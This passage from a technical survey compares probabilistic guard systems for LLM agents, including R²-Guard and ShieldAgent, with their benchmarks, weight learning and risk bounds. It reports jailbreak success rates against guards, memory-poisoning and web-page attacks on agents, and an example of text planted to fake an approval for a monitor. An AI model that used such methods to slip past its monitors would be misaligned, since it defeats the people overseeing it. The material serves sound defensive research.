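For a company policy, it is also questionable whether the rule should be uncertain at all. An unapproved outside email with customers' data violates the policy by definition, and only the facts are in doubt. ProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language, suits this situation because it attaches probabilities to facts and keeps the rules hard. Lee and Wang describe a ProbLog program as a set of independent probabilistic facts together with rules that derive further facts from them. In their notation, the office case would be:

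```
0.7 :: personal
1.0 :: outside
0.0 :: approved
unsafe ← outside, personal, not approved
```

ProbLog takes every combination of the uncertain facts, multiplies their probabilities and derives what follows. Here "unsafe" follows exactly when the message contains personal data. The probability of personal data stays at 0.70, so the probability of "unsafe" is also 0.70.

This is lower than either MLN figure because in ProbLog a message is unsafe only if a rule derives that it is. In the MLN, the rule leaves open whether a message without personal data is unsafe, so the starting value of 0.5 still affects the result. A company therefore can't move a threshold of 0.75 from one language to the other and expect it to enforce the same policy.

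An MLN can reproduce the ProbLog answer if its author makes the rule hard and adds the converse, that a message is unsafe only if all three conditions hold. Lee and Wang prove that this method works as long as the rules contain no circular dependencies. With circular rules it can fail, because an MLN allows any world that satisfies them. For example, FORGE labels an event as derived from a customer file if it depends on another event with that label. If two entries in a shared memory depended on each other, an MLN would allow a world in which each had the label because the other did, even though neither depended on a customer file. ProbLog and Datalog exclude such a world because every derivation has to start from a fact.

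ProbLog assumes that the facts are independent, which can be wrong. If a message contains a name with probability 0.5 and a phone number with probability 0.5, ProbLog calculates a 0.75 chance that it contains at least one of them. If names and numbers always occur together, the true chance is 0.5. In an MLN, an author can add a weighted rule that connects the two.

Fuzzy logic also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but they are degrees of truth. "This text identifies a customer" might be true to degree 0.7 because the description fits only a few people. A probability of 0.7 would instead mean that the detector is unsure, for example about whether a string of digits is a phone number or an order number. Fuzzy systems often take the minimum of two degrees for "and". If "this message contains personal data" has degree 0.7 and its negation has degree 0.3, the statement that both are true has degree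 0.3, whereas its probability is zero.

### The cost of inference

With one uncertain score, the office example needs only four worlds. Each further unknown atom doubles the number, so thirty unknown atoms give more than a billion worlds. Richardson and Domingos tested MLNs on a university department database with 12 predicates and 2,707 objects, which produce 4,106,841 possible ground atoms. Exact inference in an MLN is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and no known method does this quickly in every case.

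Their system reduces the work in two steps. It first builds only the part of the network that can affect the answer, starting from the queried atom and following the rules outwards until it reaches known facts. It then estimates the probability by Gibbs sampling. The sampler starts from a world that satisfies the rules well and repeatedly redraws the truth value of one atom at a time, using the current values of the atoms that share a rule with it. The estimate is the fraction of sampled worlds in which the statement is true.

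Sampling can lead the monitor to block one email and then allow an identical one. If the true probability is 0.74 and the threshold is 0.75, an estimate from 1,000 independent samples would exceed the threshold in nearly a quarter of runs. Successive Gibbs samples are not independent, so their estimates can vary even more. Exact inference avoids this because the same scores and weights always give the same probability. It may well be practical for a single tool call, since the recipient and the approval are usually known and only a few classifier scores remain uncertain.

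### Learning weights from examples

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a company can learn them from data. The usual aim is to find the weights that make the observed data most probable. For the weight of rule i, the slope of the log-probability of the data x is

∂ log P(x)/∂wᵢ = nᵢ(x) − E[nᵢ]

The first term is the number of true groundings of the rule in the data, and the second is the expected number under the current model. The algorithm raises the weight if the rule holds more often than expected and lowers it if the rule holds less often.

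Suppose reviewers examined 1,000 emails that met all three conditions of the office rule and judged 880 of them unsafe. Fitting the weight to these judgements alone gives ln(880/120), or about 2, so a weight of 2 suits a rule that has exceptions in about one case in eight. Richardson and Domingos intended MLNs for this kind of knowledge. For their university experiment, four members of the department wrote rules, including that a student has at most one adviser and that a student's adviser is an author of the student's papers. Such rules are usually true, but not always, and the combined set of 96 was contradictory. An MLN can still yield useful conclusions from such a set, whereas in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

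In larger networks, both terms of the slope are hard to compute. Counting the true groundings of even a single rule can be intractable, and the expected number requires inference over the whole model. Richardson and Domingos tried to estimate it by sampling, but the sampler did not converge in a reasonable time. They therefore maximised the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product of each atom's probability given the observed values of its neighbours and needs no inference over the whole network.

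Their method also treats any atom missing from the database as false. If a company learned weights from its incident log, every unreported leak would count as a safe email, and the weights would be too low.

### Screening text with R²-Guard

*R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) is an early system that uses MLNs to screen user prompts and LLM responses. It estimates whether a text is unsafe. It does not intercept tool calls, but a monitor could use its estimate as one predicate. The figures below come from the conference version (Kang and Li, 2025), which has more baselines and slightly better results.

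R²-Guard first uses existing classifiers to score the text for each category of harm, such as self-harm or violence, and for "unsafe" in general. It then combines the scores through 52 rules. Of these, 35 link a category to "unsafe", such as "self-harm implies unsafe", and the other 17 link categories to each other. For example, an intention to self-harm implies self-harm and excludes instructions for self-harm. As in the multiplication method described above, the value of each possible world is the product of the classifiers' likelihoods and the exponential of the summed weights of the rules it satisfies.

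The paper's running example is a text in which a woman wakes up in bed with a stranger and wants to hurt herself to numb the pain. The category scores shown are 0.32, 0.42 and 0.45, and the general score is 0.48, so a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the text. Inference in the MLN gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.63.

Weak signals can also add up when there is no real danger. If the network had only rules from categories to "unsafe", each with weight 5, a category score of 0.05 would multiply the odds of "unsafe" by about 1.05. Twenty such scores would raise the probability of "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.73. The general classifier provides some protection, because if it also gave 0.05, the probability would be only 0.13.

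The time needed to go through every world grows as 2ⁿ for n categories and conclusions, so Kang and Li also used a probabilistic circuit, a graph that calculates probabilities by sums and products, starting from simple distributions at its leaves. They sort the categories into clusters of closely related ones, run a small MLN on each cluster, and pass the resulting probability of "unsafe" to the next. Splitting twenty categories into four clusters of five, each with "unsafe" added, reduces the number of worlds from 2²¹ (about two million) to 4 × 2⁶ = 256. In the tests, inference took 6.2 milliseconds per text with the circuit and 112.3 with the MLN. The circuit is an approximation, and for the example text it gives 0.65 instead of 0.63. A full check with the LlamaGuard classifier took 1.35 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the classifier.

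### R²-Guard's results

Kang and Li compared the guards on six datasets by the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a system ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. R²-Guard averaged 0.882 with either the MLN or the circuit. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers gave 0.833, and LlamaGuard alone gave 0.772. A logic tensor network, which replaces logical operations with arithmetic on degrees of truth, much as fuzzy logic does, reached 0.835.

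Most of the improvement depended on the rules between categories. With only the rules from categories to "unsafe", the average was 0.841. Because the measure covers all thresholds at once, an operator can't use it to work out how many harmful texts would pass, or how many harmless ones the guard would stop, at a particular threshold.

The weights seem to have mattered little. Kang and Li learned them without labelled texts, by generating random category scores and labelling a case unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5. On one dataset, the learned weights scored 0.927. Giving every rule the same weight worked about as well, scoring 0.922 for a weight of 5, 0.931 for 10 and 0.928 for 1,000, which is effectively a hard rule. These results suggest that the benefit came from combining uncertain scores through sensible rules, and that grading the strength of the rules added almost nothing. Learned weights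 did better than a fixed weight of 1 on two other datasets, but this is weak evidence for learning weights because a weight of 1 is too low to make full use of the rules.

Kang and Li also tested the guards against jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a guard. They used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted how many each guard flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Aegis-Permissive, in the table below, is another trained guard model.

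| Attack | R²-Guard (MLN) | Highest classifier score | Aegis-Permissive | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.3% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| GCG, aimed at a copy of R²-Guard | 97.3% | 65.6% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| AutoDAN | 94.8% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| PAIR | 58.1% | 55.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| TAP | 37.5% | 27.8% | 29.8% | 20.2% |

GCG appends a string of characters chosen to mislead a model. Kang and Li optimised the string against a small model trained to imitate R²-Guard, not R²-Guard itself. PAIR and TAP, which have an LLM reword the request until it gets through, were both much more effective than GCG. Kang and Li state that R²-Guard's detection rate under these two attacks remains much higher than that of other guards, but in their own figures for PAIR, Aegis-Permissive and the logic tensor network had far higher detection rates than R²-Guard.

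Some of the reworded requests may have become less harmful, as when "grab the gun" turns into "grab the water gun", and a guard is right to let those through. But someone attacking the office agent would also reword requests. If every classifier gives "the dentist in Leiden" a low score, rules between categories have little evidence to combine. The test contained no harmless requests, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100% in every row.

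### Later guards

Other researchers trained guard models to reason in words before classifying a text. *GuardReasoner* (Liu et al., 2025) reports an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 21.02% above the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3's on 13 benchmarks. *RSafe* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that a guard of this type generalised better to new categories of harm and to jailbreaks. These models need no hand-written rules between categories, but their reasoning is a language model's output, so a reviewer can't inspect it in advance as they can R²-Guard's 52 rules.

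*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an LLM's answers with explicit probabilistic rules in ProbLog. It acts on the strongest single rule, so that many weak ones cannot together trigger an alarm. Kang and Li say that R²-Guard can't handle temporal rules, which would exclude most of the policies about order and history that an agent needs. *GuardAD* (2026) adds temporal rules to an MLN for models that drive cars. It applies weighted rules to a fixed window of recent moments and uses the result to correct the planned action. ShieldAgent applies weighted rules to the actions of LLM agents.

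## Weighted rules applied to agent actions

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extends R²-Guard's approach from texts to actions. ShieldAgent is an LLM agent that guards another LLM agent. At each step, it reads the other agent's proposed action, current observation and previous steps. It returns a label (safe or unsafe), a list of the rules the action breaks and a written explanation. The examples and most of the tests concern web agents, which click and type on web pages.

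### From a handbook to weighted rules

The rules come from policy documents such as the EU AI Act or the handbook of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. GPT-4o first copies out each policy with its scope, its source and the definitions of its terms. It then translates the policy into rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. GitLab's ban on unauthorised handling of confidential data produced this rule, among others:

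```
(is_confidential_data AND NOT is_authorized_user)
    IMPLIES NOT delete_data
```

Here `delete_data` is an action predicate and the other two are state predicates. ShieldAgent also has "physical rules", which relate states to each other and contain no action predicates. One such rule is that GitLab classifies private information as "red data".

GPT-4o then revises the rules in two alternating stages. In one, it splits compound rules and rewrites predicates that can't be checked from the agent's observations or history. It can start with the vaguest rules, which software finds by comparing the wording of the predicates. A predicate that resembles many others is probably vague, because useful ones tend to be specific. In the other stage, GPT-4o merges predicates and rules that mean the same thing. Merging matters more here than in Cedar, because an undetected duplicate doubles a rule's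 weight. The process stops when nothing changes or the budget runs out, and human experts may correct the result.

In the GitLab example, the list of predicates defines `user_authorized`, but the rule refers to `is_authorized_user`. The mismatch may only be a mistake in the figure, but Cedar's validator would reject a policy that used a name missing from its schema.

Finally, the software groups the rules by action. It clusters state predicates that occur in the same rule or have similar wording, then assigns each action all the rule clusters that mention it. Chen and colleagues call each action's set of rules a rule circuit. When the agent is about to delete data, ShieldAgent retrieves the circuit for deletion and skips unrelated rules, such as those about buying products.

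### Evaluating the predicates

In this format, the office policy on customers' personal data would be:

```
(outside AND customer_data AND NOT approved)
    IMPLIES NOT send_email                      weight 2
```

Suppose the office agent is about to email the packaging supplier a summary with phone numbers in it.

1. ShieldAgent identifies the action as `send_email` and retrieves its circuit.
2. It writes a plan for finding the value of each state predicate, using stored plans from similar cases as examples.
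3. It carries out the plan. A search of the history finds no approval. A small vision-language model, fine-tuned for yes-or-no questions, answers that the text contains customer data. For other predicates, ShieldAgent can call moderation services that detect harmful content.
4. It writes and runs code that checks each rule against these values. The office rule is broken.
5. It calculates probabilities with the Markov logic network and decides whether the action is safe.

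By the fourth step, every state predicate is either true or false. If a detector gives "the dentist in Leiden" a score of 0.7, that score becomes true or false before it reaches the MLN. If it becomes false, the email satisfies the rule and the rule's weight has no effect. Solko-Breslin and colleagues object to such early cut-offs because they discard information that the enforcement decision needs. Keeping the score is not hard. Chatterji and colleagues, for instance, compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the words "True" and "False" and pass the result to ProbLog.

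ShieldAgent therefore treats its rules as uncertain and its facts as certain. A company policy calls for the reverse, because only the facts are in doubt. Chen and colleagues treat the rules as uncertain because an LLM extracts them from long documents, so some may be inaccurate, and enforcing all of them as absolute could block many harmless actions.

### The test for allowing an action

ShieldAgent compares two possible worlds. The state is the same in both, but in one the agent performs the action and in the other it does not. The guard allows the action if

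P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the operator chooses. Chen and colleagues prefer this difference to a single probability, which they consider too unstable to compare with a fixed threshold.

Let S₁ be the total weight of the rules satisfied in the world with the action, and S₀ the total in the world without it. If these are the only two worlds to compare, then

P(action) − P(no action) = (e^S₁ − e^S₀)/(e^S₁ + e^S₀) = tanh(Δ/2), with Δ = S₁ − S₀.

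The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is 0 when Δ is 0. In the office example, not sending the email satisfies the rule and sending it doesn't, so Δ = −2 and the difference is tanh(−1), or about −0.76. After the employee approves the email, both worlds satisfy the rule and the difference is 0.

The GitLab rule and the office rule both have the form "if these conditions hold, do not act". The other action rules that the paper shows as extracted from policies have it too. One forbids creating content that is illegal, and another forbids sending users information that is inconsistent with its source. An agent can't break such a rule by doing nothing. If all the weights are positive, Δ is therefore zero when the action breaks no rule and negative when it breaks any:

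| Rules the action breaks | Difference | ε = −0.2 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| One of weight 0.3 | −0.15 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Two of weight 0.3 | −0.29 | Block | Block | Block |
| One of weight 1 | −0.46 | Block | Block | Block |

Rules of this form are soft only if ε is negative. At ε = 0, any violation blocks the action, so every rule is hard and its weight doesn't matter. Above zero, the guard blocks every action, including those that break no rule. Chen and colleagues recommend a higher ε where safety is more critical, but raising it above zero would stop the agent altogether.

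Even then, the guard can decide by adding up weights like penalty points, without computing probabilities. With ε = −0.2, it allows an action as long as the weights of the broken rules total no more than ln(1.2/0.8), or about 0.405. A rule of weight 0.3 therefore never blocks an action by itself, however often the agent breaks it. It affects the decision only when the same action also breaks another rule.

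Penalty points can be useful. The company could give its ban on email to the courier a weight of 10 and a rule against writing to outsiders at night a weight of 0.3. A late email to the supplier would then go through unless it also broke a second minor rule. But ordinary code could add up the points, and a reviewer would find a limit of 0.405 points easier to understand than a threshold on a difference between probabilities. The paper does not report the ε used in its tests, so readers can't tell whether the tested rules were soft.

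It is also unclear which worlds the constant Z covers. The notation implies only the two worlds above, but Chen and colleagues also describe the result as the probability of a world, which suggests a sum over all combinations of the state predicates. With three state predicates and one action, the office rule would then have 16 worlds, and the difference for the forbidden email would be only −0.057. No weight could bring it below −1/15, or about −0.067, so at ε = −0.2 the guard would allow every email. The two readings agree only at ε = 0, where the decision depends on the sign of the difference, which Z does not affect.

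### Rules that don't fit the pattern

Physical rules have no effect on this test. The rule about red data does not mention the action, so its weight is either in both S₁ and S₀ or in neither, and it cancels out. Chen and colleagues include such rules to make the guard more robust when a predicate has the wrong value. In R²-Guard, where the facts remain uncertain during inference, rules between categories improved the results most. But once ShieldAgent has given every state predicate a fixed value, physical rules can no longer correct a wrong one. Rules about other actions that are in the circuit because they share a predicate also have no effect on the test. ShieldAgent still has to evaluate the predicates of all these rules.

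A second exception comes from the prompt with which GPT-4o translates policies. As a model translation of "only authorized users can access personal data", the prompt gives:

```
(is_authorized AND has_legitimate_need)
    IMPLIES access_personal_data
```

This reverses the policy. An authorised user with a legitimate need breaks the rule by not accessing the data, while an unauthorised user can access it without breaking the rule. With a weight of 2, the difference is 0.76 for the authorised user and 0 for the unauthorised one, so at ε = 0 the guard allows both. The extracted rules in the paper's figures do not have this error, and the later revision includes a check for accuracy. But models tend to copy examples in their prompts, so a company using this method should check for reversed rules.

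A reversed rule can also outweigh a correct one. If reading a file breaks a ban of weight 1 but satisfies a reversed rule of weight 2 that doing nothing would break, then Δ = 2 − 1 = 1 and the guard allows the read.

Negative weights cause a similar problem. Training starts from random weights, and the published procedure has no step that keeps them positive. If the office rule had a weight of −1, breaking it would raise the difference to 0.46, and the guard would rate sending the customer data as better than not sending it.

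Temporal logic can also express duties, such as making an entry in the disclosure register after every outside email. An agent breaks such a rule by doing nothing. But ShieldAgent retrieves the circuit for writing an entry only when the agent proposes to write one, so it would approve a proposed entry but fail to detect a missing one.

### Learning the weights

Chen and colleagues learn the weights from examples labelled safe (y = 1) or unsafe (y = −1). The labels can come from real interactions or from simulation, as in R²-Guard. Training minimises the average of this loss:

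max(0, −y · [P(action) − P(no action)])

The loss is positive when the guard scores the wrong world higher, for example when a safe action has a negative difference. But when rules only forbid actions and have positive weights, the difference is never above zero, so an unsafe example never adds to the loss. A safe example that breaks a rule does add to it, and training then lowers that rule's weight.

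In the earlier example, 880 of the 1,000 emails that met the office rule's conditions were unsafe and 120 were safe. The average loss is 0.12 · tanh(w/2) for a positive weight w, all from the safe emails, and 0.88 · tanh(|w|/2) for a negative weight, all from the unsafe ones. The loss is smallest at w = 0, where the rule has no effect and the guard allows all 1,000 emails at ε = 0. Maximum likelihood gave a weight of about 2 for the same data.

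If instead only unsafe emails ever broke the rule, any positive weight would give a loss of zero, so the rule would keep its random starting weight. At ε = −0.2, the guard would enforce the rule only if that weight exceeded 0.405.

The usual hinge loss avoids this with a margin, which means an example counts as correct only if the difference is on the right side of zero by a certain amount. With a margin of 0.5, the best weight for the 1,000 emails would be ln 3, about 1.1. ShieldAgent flagged most unsafe behaviour in the tests below, so the weights it used can't all have been zero. The code may include a margin that the printed formula omits, training may have stopped early, or safe examples may rarely have broken a rule. In any case, the formula gives no reason to treat a learned weight as a measure of a rule's importance.

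### ShieldAgent-Bench

To test the guard, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called ShieldAgent-Bench from 960 instructions for web agents in six environments, including a shop, a discussion forum, a map service and GitLab. They recorded safe runs, then attacked the agent to produce unsafe ones. They used two attacks, AgentPoison, which plants malicious examples in the agent's memory, and AdvWeb, which makes hidden changes to the web page. Human annotators checked each run's label and the list of policies it violated.

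The size of the benchmark is unclear. The main text gives 3,110 unsafe runs, but a table in the appendix lists 1,555 unsafe and 1,555 safe runs, for a total of 3,110. The introduction gives 2,000 pairs of instructions and runs, and the abstract gives 3,000. If each of the 960 instructions had one safe run and one unsafe run per attack, as the text describes, the total would be 2,880. The project page, *Shielding Agents via Verifiable Safety Policy Reasoning*, gives the number of instructions as 2,000.

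All the guards received the same policies. In "direct prompt", GPT-4o judged the run against the whole policy at once. In "rule by rule", it checked each rule separately, and one violation was enough to flag the run. GuardAgent is an earlier guard in which an LLM writes checking code. Each cell gives the result for poisoned memory first and altered web pages second:

| Guard | Accuracy | False positives | Seconds per sample |
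|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 73.3% / 75.8% | 7.6% / 6.6% | 6.3 / 6.7 |
| Rule by rule | 82.0% / 81.6% | 18.1% / 15.0% | 75.3 / 80.1 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4% / 84.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% | 62.3 / 58.7 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4% / 91.7% | 5.6% / 4.0% | 31.1 / 33.8 |

False positives are safe runs that the guard flagged, so they correspond to false denials. The paper does not list false permissions, but if there were as many safe runs as unsafe ones, its other figures imply that ShieldAgent missed about 13% of the unsafe runs. The 90.1% recall in the abstract is a different measure, the share of broken rules that ShieldAgent listed.

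The abstract also claims an improvement of 11.3% over prior methods. That matches the relative gain over the rule-by-rule check, from an average accuracy of 81.8% to 91.1%. The gain over the best competitor, GuardAgent, which averaged 83.1%, is about 8 percentage points. The claimed reductions of 64.7% in queries and 58.2% in time are also relative to the rule-by-rule check, the slowest method in the table.

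ShieldAgent clearly outperforms the others here, but the experiment can't show that weighted rules are why. It also differs from them in how it retrieves rules, plans its checks and evaluates predicates with fine-tuned models. At ε = 0 with rules that only forbid actions, ShieldAgent and the rule-by-rule check would apply the same criterion, and the whole gap would come from more accurate predicates. The paper doesn't test a version with equal weights or hard rules, which would settle the question. In Kang and Li's own tests of R²-Guard, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones.

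On three existing benchmarks, ShieldAgent's accuracy was between 86.9% and 94.1%, averaging about 7 points above GuardAgent's. The ShieldAgent paper had to add policies and recorded runs to these benchmarks. According to the caption of the detailed table for one of them, AgentHarm, the numbers "have been slightly perturbed" by 0.1 in an alternating pattern. A change of that size can't affect the ranking, but the caption gives no reason for it, and the table no longer reports the exact measurements.

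### Compliance while the agent works

A more realistic experiment had each guard check a web agent's actions step by step and give it feedback, so that the agent could change course. Chen and colleagues report the share of successful runs that complied with the policy:

| Environment | Agent alone | With GuardAgent | With ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 46.8% | 57.9% | 65.3% |
| Content management | 53.2% | 61.5% | 68.4% |
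| Reddit-style forum | 45.9% | 54.8% | 60.2% |
| GitLab | 22.8% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Maps | 67.9% | 74.3% | 80.5% |
| Customer management | 36.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |

Compliance on GitLab more than doubled, but about half of the successful runs still broke a policy. A monitor that evaluated every predicate correctly and blocked every forbidden action would have reached 100%. Agent-C reached 100% on its customer-service tasks, but it had far fewer rules to enforce, and a program can read the arguments of its tool calls directly. The figures also cover only successful runs, so they don't show how many tasks the agent failed because of the guard.

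The two attacks in the benchmark, AgentPoison and AdvWeb, target the web agent, not ShieldAgent, which then judges what the agent did. An attacker who knew about ShieldAgent could also plant text for it to read, since it examines the same pages and history as the agent. A sentence on the page such as "the account holder approved this deletion on Monday" might make a search for approval succeed. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) counts ShieldAgent among the guards that cannot guarantee anything, because it relies on LLMs to retrieve and carry out its checks.

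### Later comparisons

The results date from early 2025 and depend on GPT-4o, so a newer model might well evaluate the predicates better. Agents have changed too. Hong and colleagues found that, without any guard, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of τ²-Bench runs that violated a requirement from 52% to 20%. A guard that flags 4 or 5% of safe runs is harder to justify if the agent makes fewer mistakes.

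The closest thing to an independent test of ShieldAgent comes from *QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a competing guard for groups of agents. Its figures for ShieldAgent's accuracy on one benchmark and false-positive rates on two match the ShieldAgent paper to the decimal, so the team probably copied them instead of running the system again. In new measurements on AgentHarm, ShieldAgent added 62% to the agent's running time, compared with 33% for QuadSentinel.

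Yang and colleagues argue that explicit true-or-false rules are easier to audit than the probabilities of an MLN. They report that their system, QuadSentinel, has an accuracy of 93.6% on ST-WebAgentBench, 2.5 percentage points above ShieldAgent. This doesn't show that unweighted rules are better, because QuadSentinel differs from ShieldAgent in many other ways. QuadSentinel also isn't deterministic, because an LLM referee makes the final decision and can permit an action that violates a rule. In one example, the referee permitted the deletion of a temporary log file that another component had wrongly marked as critical.

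Some tests of "ShieldAgent" concern a different system from the guard with weighted rules. The benchmark AgentSafetyBench has an evaluator with the same name, a language model fine-tuned to judge the safety of an agent's behaviour. *AgentAuditor* (2025) examines that evaluator and concludes that its developers probably overestimated its accuracy. *StepGuard* (2026) labels its baseline "ShieldAgent-THU", apparently to prevent confusion. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that a "ShieldAgent" detected only about 10% of the harmful cases in AgentHarm. It describes this system as a trained model with no separate LLM behind it, which fits the evaluator and not the guard with weighted rules.

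ShieldAgent takes 31 to 34 seconds per sample, and nearly all of that must be spent on its ten or so GPT-4o queries, since R²-Guard's inference with 52 rules took about a tenth of a second. A guard that skips the explicit rules can be much faster. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) describes PolicyGuard-4B, a small trained model that judges a proposed action in 26.8 milliseconds. The comparison is rough, because a ShieldAgent sample is a whole run rather than a single action, and the benchmarks differ. PolicyGuard-4B blocked 72% of the violating actions that a web agent proposed, but it does not produce a list of checked predicates for a reviewer to examine.

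### Granting permission with weights

ShieldAgent checks for unsafe actions. If an action breaks no rule, or no rule covers it, the difference is 0 and ShieldAgent allows it at ε = 0. A default-deny authorisation system would have to block an action that no rule covers.

An MLN could do this with a positive ε and rules like the reversed one in the prompt. Suppose the company sets ε to 0.5, which requires Δ to be at least 1.1, and writes the permission "approved IMPLIES send_email" with a weight of 3. An approved email gets a difference of 0.91 and is sent. An unapproved email gets 0 and is blocked, as is any call the policy doesn't cover.

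If the company adds its ban on email to the courier with a weight of 1, Δ for an approved email to the courier falls from 3 to 2. The difference is still 0.76, so the email is sent. The ban blocks the email only if its weight is above 1.9. If someone later adds another permission of weight 3 that covers the same email, the ban needs a weight above 4.9, whereas a Cedar forbid policy would need no change.

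No published system appears to use a Markov logic network to grant permissions to an agent. Recent authorisation systems use a model to interpret the situation and fixed rules to make the decision. In *MetaPermit* (2026), an LLM fills in five attributes of a proposed call, such as whether the action is risky and whether the arguments fit the user's goal, and the system then applies an ordered list of rules to reach a decision. In *FAVA* (2026), an LLM translates the task into a structured description of permissions, other software builds a graph from that description, and an SMT solver checks the graph. The formal guarantee covers only what happens after the evidence is in the graph.

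Work in this field rarely uses probabilities of any kind. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists ProbGuard as the only study in its collection on probabilistic safety. ProbGuard uses a Markov chain, a model of how likely the agent is to move from one state to the next, and has no weighted logical rules. The system by Solko-Breslin and colleagues is closer to authorisation because it allows or blocks individual tool calls based on a probability, but it attaches probabilities to the facts and keeps the policy's rules hard.

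## Bounding the risk when the facts are uncertain

A personal-data detector may output a probability. A monitor can use a cut-off to convert this to a yes or no, as a Datalog engine such as FORGE's requires, or it can carry the probability through the rules and compare the resulting risk with a limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists monitors that output a probability of violation as a research gap. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and other institutions, developed such a monitor in June 2026.

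### What a cut-off loses

In one of their examples, two messages are sensitive with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the engine records both as harmless and lets through a call that sends them. The chance that at least one is sensitive can be much higher than either figure, depending on how the two facts are related:

| | Independent | Never both sensitive | Second sensitive only if first is |
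|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensitive | 0.11 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only the first | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Only the second | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| At least one | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

All three columns are consistent with the detector's output, which gives a probability for each message but no information about the two together. A company that blocks calls with a risk of 0.6 or more would allow this call if it assumed independence and block it if it assumed the worst case.

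A lower cut-off would not solve the problem. With a cut-off of 0.2, the engine would block the pair, but it would also block the second message on its own, whose risk is only 0.25. It would still let through twenty messages that each have a 0.1 probability of being sensitive, although the chance that at least one is sensitive would be 88% if they were independent.

Cut-offs can also make a monitor too strict. Suppose a rule forbids a call only if two conditions both hold, and each has a probability of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the engine treats both as true and blocks the call, even though the probability that both hold is at most 0.6 and may be as low as 0.2.

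### Facts that fail together

ProbLog would multiply the probabilities, which is correct only for independent facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. If the tool fails with probability p, independence implies that it fails both times with probability p². But a tool that misses a phone number on the first run will miss it again on the second, so the true risk is still p.

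Using two instances of a model as separate checks may help just as little. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one failed. At that rate, if each agent fails 10% of the time, both fail about 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures. Choosing the two different models from different vendors made no significant further difference.

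These were general agents rather than personal-data detectors, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more when the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. A company that replaces two mediocre detectors with two good ones may therefore gain less from the second detector than it expects.

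Assuming independence can cause large errors. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small medical program that uses illustrative figures. An abnormal heart trace has a probability of 3% in general but 90% in patients with chest pain and a high level of the protein troponin. Assuming independence gives a 0.07% chance of heart disease, but the program's figures imply 1.5–2.1%, which is more than twenty times as high.

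The paper's system, Praline, extends Datalog by letting users state the dependencies they know. If this information is incomplete, Praline returns a range of probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use Praline as their main point of comparison.

### Measuring a failure rate

The calculation starts from limits on the probability of each uncertain fact. A company can get these limits for a redaction tool by testing it on texts with known personal data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. If the tool never fails in 300 trials, the upper limit u at 95% confidence solves (1 − u)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so u is about 1%. A tool with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

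Each limit could be wrong. If a policy relies on five tested tools, five limits at 95% confidence guarantee only 75% confidence that all of them hold. Using 99% confidence for each tool restores 95% for the whole set, but it raises the limit from 300 trials without a failure to 1.5%.

Real tools can be far worse than that. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) examined the redaction of names in criminal case files. OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of cases, Microsoft's Presidio in 71.3%, and GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool running on GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tool, and a single missed name counts the whole case as a failure.

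A limit also applies only to texts like those in the test. According to *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, Presidio found 7% of highly sensitive items and only 2% of partial mentions. If a company tested Presidio only on full names and phone numbers, the resulting limit would be almost no use for estimating how often it misses phrases like "the dentist in Leiden".

### From the facts to a bound

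Suppose the office agent redacts the complaints file, adds some notes and emails the combined summary to the packaging supplier. With the probabilities from a similar example by Solko-Breslin and colleagues, the program would be:

```
0.9 :: sensitive(complaints).
0.2 :: sensitive(notes).
0.1 :: redaction_fails.

sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(complaints), redaction_fails.
sensitive(summary)  :- sensitive(redacted).
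sensitive(summary)  :- sensitive(notes).
```

The monitor adds rules like these as the agent works, using a table of what each tool does to sensitive data. Before the email goes out, it calculates the highest possible probability of `sensitive(summary)`:

1. The redacted file is sensitive only if the complaints were sensitive and redaction failed. The probability of both can't exceed the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1, so it is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if the tool fails only on files that contain personal data.
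2. The summary is sensitive if either the redacted file or the notes are. That probability is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which it reaches if the two are never sensitive together.

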